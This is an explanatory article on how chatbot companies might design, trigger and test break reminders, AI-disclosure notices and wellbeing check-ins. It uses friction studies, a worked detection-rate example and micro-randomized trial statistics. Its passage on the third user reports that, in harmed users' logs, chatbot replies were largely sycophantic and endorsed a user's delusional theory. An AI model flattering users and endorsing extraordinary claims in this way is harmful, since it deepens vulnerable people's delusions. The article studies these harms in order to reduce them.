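Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also hurt them. Some people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that someone who already feels isolated would feel more so if told that their one source of support is a machine. In the most extreme case, the user might see dying as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo notes that such a wish appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

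This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the notices cause these harms. The death shows that a user can want to join a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a reminder produced the wish. The main point, that users already know what the notices tell them, also has exceptions. Many of the harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied believed that their chatbot was conscious, so telling them otherwise would not be redundant. A notice might come too late for them, since a person with a fixed belief can explain it away as something the company forced the chatbot to write. It might do more for someone who has only begun to wonder whether the chatbot is conscious.

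The disagreement is therefore partly about which users lawmakers have in mind. A notice is probably harmless to someone planning a holiday, might help someone who is becoming confused, and could be cruel to someone who is lonely and already knows what it says. A timer can't distinguish between these users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation, and call for research on when to send the notices and when to pause them.

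A company that must show a notice every three hours may not be legally allowed to pause it, but it can usually choose some of the wording. "This is an AI" is accurate and brief. If a user has been talking about loneliness, the company could add an offer to help them contact someone they know. The offer would need testing too, because it could hurt someone who has nobody to contact.

A break reminder doesn't describe what the chatbot is, so much of this criticism doesn't apply to it. But it does suggest that the user should leave, which could feel like rejection when it comes from a simulated friend. Putting the message in a separate box from the company, as ChatGPT's pop-up does, may make it feel less personal than having the character say it.

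### Friction inside a chatbot

Chatbot designers can also add friction to each exchange instead of interrupting the session. Chen and Gero tested six ways of doing this with 24 people, who wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. They gave the same rating to paragraphs they wrote with ordinary ChatGPT and with no help.

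| Version | What changed for the user | Sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Nothing | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Had to hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| User Echo | Had to draft an answer before the chatbot replied | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Could see the reply for only 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| Less is More | Received one sentence per reply | 3.4 |
| Think Multiplier | Had to write at least 20 words per request | 3.9 |
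| Elenchus | Received only questions in reply | 4.3 |
| No chatbot | Wrote alone | 4.7 |

Every version with friction also increased frustration. Writing without a chatbot was quicker on average than using any of the six designs. It also gave people a stronger sense of ownership, which matters if the aim is for them to do their own writing.

Participants' reactions depended on the kind of effort required. Questions made some participants think harder about their argument, although one who already knew what to say found them frustrating. Timer Lockout mostly made people angry. One said that its only use would be to frustrate the user, and another called it a waste of time. This suggests that an obstacle meant to support wellbeing should relate to the reason for stopping, unlike, for example, making a tired user hold down four keys.

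People also found ways around the rules. When the chatbot required twenty words, one participant padded requests with strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. A check-in that requires a written answer would probably get many replies like "fine" or "asdf", so a company shouldn't treat every answer as evidence of how the user feels.

Friction can make a conversation longer. With one-sentence replies, people sent an average of 6.0 messages per task, compared with 2.1 for ordinary ChatGPT. They broke a large request into small ones. If a company shortened its chatbot's replies to discourage long sessions, the message count might rise, and a trigger based on that count would then fire more often for reasons unrelated to the user's wellbeing.

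The study took each person about an hour and measured writing, memory and effort, but not mood, sleep or loneliness. Nobody in it was trying to leave a conversation. It shows that users notice friction and adapt to it within minutes, but not whether friction would help the woman at midnight.

### When restrictions drive people away

Some teenagers have said that frustration, which designers usually see as a drawback, led them to stop using Character.AI or cut down. In their study of Reddit posts about the platform, Namvarpour and colleagues found that some teenagers were fed up with restrictions and other changes to it. Others had recognized that their use was harming them, or had become busier with friends and offline life.

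An irritating change does some good if it ends a habit that was making a teenager lose sleep, but irritating users is an unreliable method. The posts don't show how many teenagers stayed away or how many moved to another chatbot. Someone who relied on a character for comfort might also be distressed to lose it suddenly, and a gradual limit would reduce that risk.

In November 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, a much stricter limit than any break reminder. The posts end in April 2025, so they can't show its effects. To judge it, researchers would have to follow teenagers who lost access and find out whether they slept more and saw more of their friends, or gave a false age to use another service.

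One of four design principles that Namvarpour and colleagues propose is that companion chatbots should be easy to leave. A reminder with a clear exit fits this principle, and so does a character that says goodnight when the user says "I have to go." That reply may do more to help someone stop than a pop-up an hour earlier.

### When a check-in feels patronizing

Some of the Claude users who disliked being told to go to sleep might have disliked it even at midnight, because people can object at any hour to being told what to do. Meinhardt and colleagues measured this reaction, known as reactance, with statements such as "I don't want the intervention to tell me what to do".

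Reminders are somewhat less insulting when users choose them. "You asked for a reminder after an hour" refers to the user's own decision, whereas "You should take a break" gives the company's opinion. Even so, one Wellspent user found the reminders annoying while enjoying social media in moderation, and moved the threshold whenever they wanted a longer session. That may have been sensible, but a limit that someone can change in a few seconds may not be in place when they need it.

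Asking users about their state of mind is more delicate than mentioning the time. Someone writing a sad story, or grieving in an ordinary way, may feel that the company has classed them as ill. This reaction would often be justified, because most check-ins for a rare harm will reach people who don't have it. The question "Is this conversation still helping?" is about the chatbot's performance, so a healthy user can answer it without having to prove they are well.

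Anthropic takes similar care with its monthly recap of a person's Claude use. It says that sensitive or distress-related topics never come first or appear with counts or percentages, and that the recap may include support resources alongside them. A user who read that 23% of their conversations had been about feeling worthless might well take it as a diagnosis. But some people would want to know, and a count, if they had asked to see it, could help them notice that they now discuss the same fear every night.

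## Writing the trigger rule and testing it

The table compares the four main signals and frequency of use. The ratings are judgements, and the last column counts only evidence from chatbots.

| Signal | Harm it could foresee | Data needed | Main false positive | Ease of evasion | Intrusiveness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Lost sleep | Timestamps | A long work session | Easy, by pausing or changing device | Low | Weak for one session, better for daily totals |
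| Message count | Worsening replies from the chatbot | A counter | Fast role-play or voice chat | Easy, by opening a new chat | Low | Fair for some models, little for users |
| Semantic repetition | Rumination, reassurance-seeking | Text of current and past messages | Debugging and redrafting | Moderate, by changing app | High | No direct test |
| Sentiment | Worsening distress | Text of messages | Grief and sad fiction | Easy for anyone who hides their feelings | High | Good for explicit risk, poor for harm caused by chatting |
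| Frequency of use | Emotional dependence | Visits linked to an account | A job that requires the chatbot | Moderate, with a second account | Moderate | One survey of self-described dependence |

A recent randomized trial suggests that minutes of use are an even weaker guide. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by about 0.10 standard deviations), although most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. People who had estimated more minutes of daily use benefited no more than light users, but people with older accounts benefited more. Account age would still make a poor trigger, since every account gets older. The trial also tested giving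 up AI altogether, not stopping after an hour.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on companions mixed, because other studies found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on social health. A company therefore has reason to ask heavy users how they are doing, but not to tell them they have a problem.

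### A rule for an invented assistant

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant with 1,000,000 weekly users. No single signal covers all the harms, so its rule has five parts. The numbers in the rule are starting points for testing.

| Part | Condition | Response | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit risk | A message states an intention to die or to hurt someone | Immediate crisis support, and no optional prompts for the rest of the session | None |
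| Legal timer | The session reaches the interval that the law sets for this user | A notice that the assistant is an AI, with a suggestion to take a break | Set by law |
| Usage check | Use in the past seven days exceeds seven hours and is at least twice the weekly average of the user's first eight weeks | Nothing visible, but the content check runs | One week |
| Content check | Recent messages contain a recurring worry, a statement of dependence, or replies that endorse extraordinary claims | One check-in about what the software found | One week |
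| Repeated triggers | The content check finds something three times in 28 days | A message between conversations, offering a daily limit, quiet hours and ways to reach a person | 28 days |

The software looks for explicit risk in every message, however much or little the person uses the assistant.

The timer's interval depends on the user's age and location, and lawyers would have to decide which of the companion-chatbot laws cover a general assistant. Some laws also prescribe part of the wording. New York's notice must say that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to MSUToday (2026). Where the law requires only a notice, the company can put the break suggestion in the same box, so that it interrupts a long session once instead of twice. From July 2027, children in California will need a separate session limit.

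The usage check needs only dates and times. It compares the past week with the user's first eight weeks, not with last month, so it also detects slow growth. The seven-hour minimum excludes someone whose use has grown from five minutes a week to fifteen. New users have no history, so the company could apply a flat threshold to them, perhaps twenty hours a week.

For the content check, a language model reads a sample of recent messages. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested the feasibility of a more intensive check, in which a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.1, examined each user message and each reply, along with the whole preceding conversation, for signs of a one-sided relationship with the chatbot. Doing that for everybody would be expensive and would mean inspecting a million people's conversations to find a small number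 in trouble. In a two-stage rule, the software checks for these signs only when someone's use is already unusual.

### What the usage check saves

The earlier false-alarm calculation assumed a million users, 1,500 of them affected, and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector gave 1,200 true alerts and 49,925 false ones.

Now suppose the usage check runs first and selects 60% of the affected users and 5% of the unaffected users. That leaves 900 affected users and 49,925 unaffected ones. The same detector, used for the content check, correctly flags 720 of the affected users and wrongly flags 2,496 of the unaffected ones. The positive predictive value rises from 2.3% to 22%, and the software reads the conversations of about 5% of users.

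But the rule now misses 780 of the 1,500, including anyone whose use hasn't changed. The calculation also assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated. A novelist finishing a bleak book may pass both, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Similar reasoning supports a stronger response after repeated triggers. If the content detector's mistakes were random, a second flag would raise the chance that a user is really affected from 22% to 82%. But software tends to misread the same people repeatedly, so the true figure lies between those two. That is high enough to justify a longer message with more options, but not to lock an adult's account.

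### Setting thresholds from an alert budget

An alert budget is the number of interruptions a user will tolerate over some period. Designers who use one decide how many prompts are acceptable, then adjust the thresholds to fit. Most designers instead choose a threshold first and then find out how many prompts it produces.

There is no established figure for chatbots. A company could estimate one by showing prompts more often to small random groups and noting when people start switching them off. If it settles on an average of one optional check-in per user per year and has a million users, it could send about 19,200 check-ins a week.

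| Thresholds | Usage check selects | Content detector | Affected users reached | Others interrupted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% of affected users, 5% of others | 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 720 | 2,496 | 22% |
| Loose | 80% of affected users, 15% of others | 90% sensitivity, 88% specificity | 1,080 | 17,973 | 5.7% |

Both settings fit the budget. The loose setting reaches 360 more affected users but interrupts about 15,500 more people who are fine, or 43 for each additional affected user. That may be acceptable if the check-in is one gentle question. But having budget left isn't a good enough reason to loosen the thresholds, since the budget is an upper limit.

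An average can also hide a few people who get a prompt every week, so the budget needs a maximum for each person, which the minimum gaps provide. Legal notices should count towards that maximum even though the company can't withhold them, because to the user they are another interruption, whichever department sends them.

Before showing users any messages, the company can run the rule silently and count how often it would have fired. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a similar step planned for Wysa, a chatbot used in the study by people with chronic pain. The researchers will first run a four-week trial to learn how often users meet each rule's conditions and respond to the resulting intervention. They will then use those numbers to design a twelve-week trial of the interventions.

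### Three users

The programmer used the assistant for ten hours a week in her first two months. This week she has a deadline and has used it for 45 hours, so the content check runs. It finds error messages and the same request repeated nine times, but no recurring worry, so she sees nothing except a legal notice if she works for three hours without a long enough pause. That is the right result, but the software had to read her employer's code to reach it. If the project lasts five weeks, with one content check a week and a 5% chance of random error in each, she has a 23% chance of at least one pointless check-in.

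The lonely user began with three hours a week and now chats for ninety minutes every night, or ten and a half hours a week. No session reaches three hours, so the timer never fires. But her use has more than tripled, and the content check finds a message in which she says nobody else asks about her day. She sees the question "You've been here most evenings lately. Is that working for you?" with the buttons "Yes", "Not really" and "Don't ask for three months". If she presses "Yes", the company should accept her answer, because she may well be right.

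But if she had chatted for ninety minutes a night from her first week, the rule would never have counted her use as unusual. This is a serious gap, since some people turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely. The designer could add a condition to the usage check, such as use after 10 p.m. on 25 of the past 28 nights. This would also select shift workers, but they would get a check-in only if the content check found something.

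The third user had used the assistant for about three hours a week for two years. He now spends five hours a day using it to work on a theory of gravity that he believes will change physics. A trigger based on sadness would not fire, because he is delighted with the theory, but his use passes seven hours by the second day.

The content check would probably find warning signs. In the logs of harmed users that Moore and colleagues studied, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and more than 80% of the chatbot's messages had markers of sycophancy. If the delusional messages were spread evenly, a sample of twenty user messages would miss them all only about 3% of the time. They are probably clustered, so the software should sample from several points in the conversation.

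On the second day, he gets a check-in offering to help him find someone who could test the theory, and he closes it. Under the one-week gap, the next two could come on days 9 and 16. Allan Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks, so this is much too slow. The designer should shorten the gap to two days when the content check finds the chatbot endorsing extraordinary claims. The chatbot's replies should change at once, with less praise and more attention to evidence against the theory. Those changes don't count against the alert budget because they don't interrupt him.

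### Letting users set their own trigger

The company could ask new users whether they want a reminder, and after how long, instead of leaving the choice in a settings menu. A user's own limit would then replace the company's optional break reminder, but not the legally required timer or the response to explicit risk. Prompts that users request needn't count towards the alert budget.

People can loosen a limit just when it starts to matter, so the company could apply a stricter limit immediately but a looser one only from the next morning. A user who turned off the reminder at 1 a.m. would still see it that night, but could dismiss it and keep chatting.

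The check for unusual use should be on by default, with a clear way to turn it off, so that it also covers people who never set a limit.

### Micro-randomized trials

*Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015), introduced a design that suits this problem well. It randomly assigns a prompt or no prompt at each eligible moment, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person only once. Because the same person gets a prompt on some occasions and not on others, researchers can see whether a prompt works, in what circumstances, and whether its effect fades.

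One example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, or up to 210 times per person, the app chose at random whether to suggest some activity. The researchers set the chance of a suggestion at 40% instead of 50% to avoid wearing people out, and sent none to people who were driving, were already walking or had snoozed the app.

Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, define the effect of a prompt at decision point t as

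β(t) = E[Y | I = 1, A = 1] − E[Y | I = 1, A = 0]

Here Y is the outcome shortly afterwards, such as whether the user is still chatting. I is 1 if the moment is eligible, and A is 1 if the software shows the prompt. E means the average, so β(t) is the average outcome with a prompt minus the average without one, at eligible moments only.

Liao and colleagues point out that the people who remain eligible for prompts change during a trial. If annoyed users switch the prompts off, they drop out of the calculation, and the prompts may seem to stay effective only because the remaining users tolerate them. A company should therefore report how many moments remain eligible each week alongside the prompts' effect.

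For the invented assistant, a moment is eligible when the content check has found something and the minimum gap has passed. The software then shows the check-in half the time. It must not withhold crisis support or a required notice for an experiment, but it can randomize the optional break suggestion that accompanies the notice.

The trial can also compare several wordings. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, give a method for trials with a yes-or-no outcome and more than two options, such as no prompt, a statement of the time, and a question. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, compares a neutral reminder with two that are more persuasive. This separates the effect of the words from the effect of being interrupted, but it can't show whether any reminder is better than none, so the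 company would want to compare persuasive reminders with both a neutral reminder and no reminder.

Lin and Qian also explain that this kind of effect depends on the trial's prompting policy. It is the effect of one more prompt on people who already receive prompts at the trial's rate. To compare a service that has prompts with one that has none, the company would instead have to leave the optional prompts off for a random group of users for several months.

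### How many moments the trial needs

Suppose that 60% of users are still chatting thirty minutes after an eligible moment, and the company wants to detect a fall to 57%. The usual formula for the number of moments in each arm (with a prompt and without), for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the conventional 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43] ÷ (0.60 − 0.57)² ≈ 4,230

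The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall of only three percentage points requires a large n. About 3,200 check-ins a week become due under the strict thresholds, so the trial would have enough moments in under three weeks.

This assumes that the moments are independent, but moments from the same person resemble one another. If the company assigned each user to one arm, with ten moments per user and a correlation of 0.2 between a user's moments, it would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many moments, or about 11,800 per arm.

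Randomizing each moment avoids most of that penalty because each user contributes to both arms. The trial still needs more moments if the prompt works on some people and backfires on others. If the effect varies between users with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the trial needs roughly 4,700 moments per arm when each user contributes ten, and 8,600 when each contributes a hundred. Collecting more moments from the same few users therefore can't replace recruiting more users.

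HeartSteps could use as few as 43 participants because each had so many decision points. A chatbot user who is eligible at most once a week is more like the visitors in *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, a protocol for trials on a mental health website with only two decision points per visit. The statistical power of those trials depends mainly on the number of people.

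The company also needs to know whether the check-in helps the people it is for. Only 22% of the flagged users are affected, so detecting the same fall in that 22% alone would take about twelve weeks. The company would also need a way to identify them, such as a follow-up questionnaire.

### What to measure after the session

Whether someone stops chatting is easy to record, but it is a weak outcome measure because bad results would also count as successes. The lonely user may close the app and lie awake, or switch to a competitor's. The programmer may stop because the prompt annoyed her, and finish her work an hour late as a result. Someone who was about to mention suicide may leave without doing so.

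Sleep is the natural later outcome to measure for a late-night reminder. The next morning, the company could ask a random sample of users what time they fell asleep, including users who were due a reminder but didn't get one.

Loneliness changes more slowly, and those changes are much harder to detect. A trial with a single questionnaire at the end would need about 1,570 people per group to detect the small difference that Zhao and colleagues found. A break reminder is a far milder intervention, and if it had a tenth of the effect, the trial would need about 157,000 per group, although adjusting for earlier scores would reduce this number. If a small company finds no effect on loneliness, that is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

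Direct questions about dependence, asking whether users have lost sleep, neglected friends or tried and failed to cut down, would be easier to interpret than the current scales. Milton and colleagues found that scores on those scales matched poorly with whether young adults described themselves as dependent.

The return pattern comes from the company's records and should include the time until the user comes back, total use over the following week, and the number of late nights over the following month. Records are preferable to users' memories. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

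To study whether users switch to another chatbot after a reminder, a company needs data from outside its own service. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants, so their participants couldn't easily move from ChatGPT to a rival in that browser. A reminder doesn't block other chatbots. The company could ask volunteers to install an extension that records visits to other chatbots, but not the conversations, and then check whether a shorter session on its own service led to a longer one elsewhere.

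### Signs that the rule is failing

If nearly everyone dismisses the prompt, that is a warning sign, and if people stop just as often when it isn't shown, it has clearly failed. If the time people take to close it falls from four seconds to half a second, that suggests they no longer read it.

Alerts may also concentrate in one language group. Suppose Portuguese speakers make up 8% of users but receive 30% of check-ins. They may be in more trouble than other users, or the content check may be misreading their messages. Fluent readers should examine a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations in each language, with users' consent, including languages with hardly any alerts. Moore and colleagues excluded logs in languages other than English, so their study doesn't show whether their warning signs work in other languages.

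If a prompt appears at message 100 and people open new chats to reset the counter, the company will see an unusual number of chats ending at 97, 98 or 99. The invented rule counts time across all of an account's chats, so opening a new chat doesn't delay the prompt, but switching to a second account still would. A company that sees many chats ending just before the prompt should also ask why people want to avoid it.

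People may stop writing about their feelings after a check-in. This failure is easy to miss because the number of alerts would fall and the rule would seem to be working. Comparing later conversations after moments with and without a check-in could reveal it, but that would require reading more private messages, which might make the problem worse.

### Who tunes the prompt

A company that earns more when people use its product has a conflict of interest when it tunes a prompt meant to reduce use. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI adjusts its own reminders while measuring success by return visits. That measure gives the company no reason to discourage a user who comes back every night.

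A team can end up with an ineffective reminder without acting in bad faith. Suppose it tests ten versions and, as companies commonly do, rejects any that reduces the number of people returning the following week. The versions that change people's habits are the most likely to fail that test, so after a few rounds the team will have a polite, well-liked reminder that has no effect on those habits.

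A company can legitimately weaken a prompt for reasons such as complaints, distress or too many false alarms, but not because of lost revenue. Before the trial starts, it should write down its outcomes, thresholds and reasons for changing the rule, and give the decision to a team with no growth targets. Zhao and colleagues similarly registered their plan in advance and listed where they departed from it.

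Outsiders also need to see results a company would rather not announce. A Santa Clara University article quotes Steven Adler warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A regular report could give the number of prompts, how often users stopped with and without them, and every change to the thresholds. An independent group could hold the random assignments and publish the later outcomes whether or not the prompt worked.
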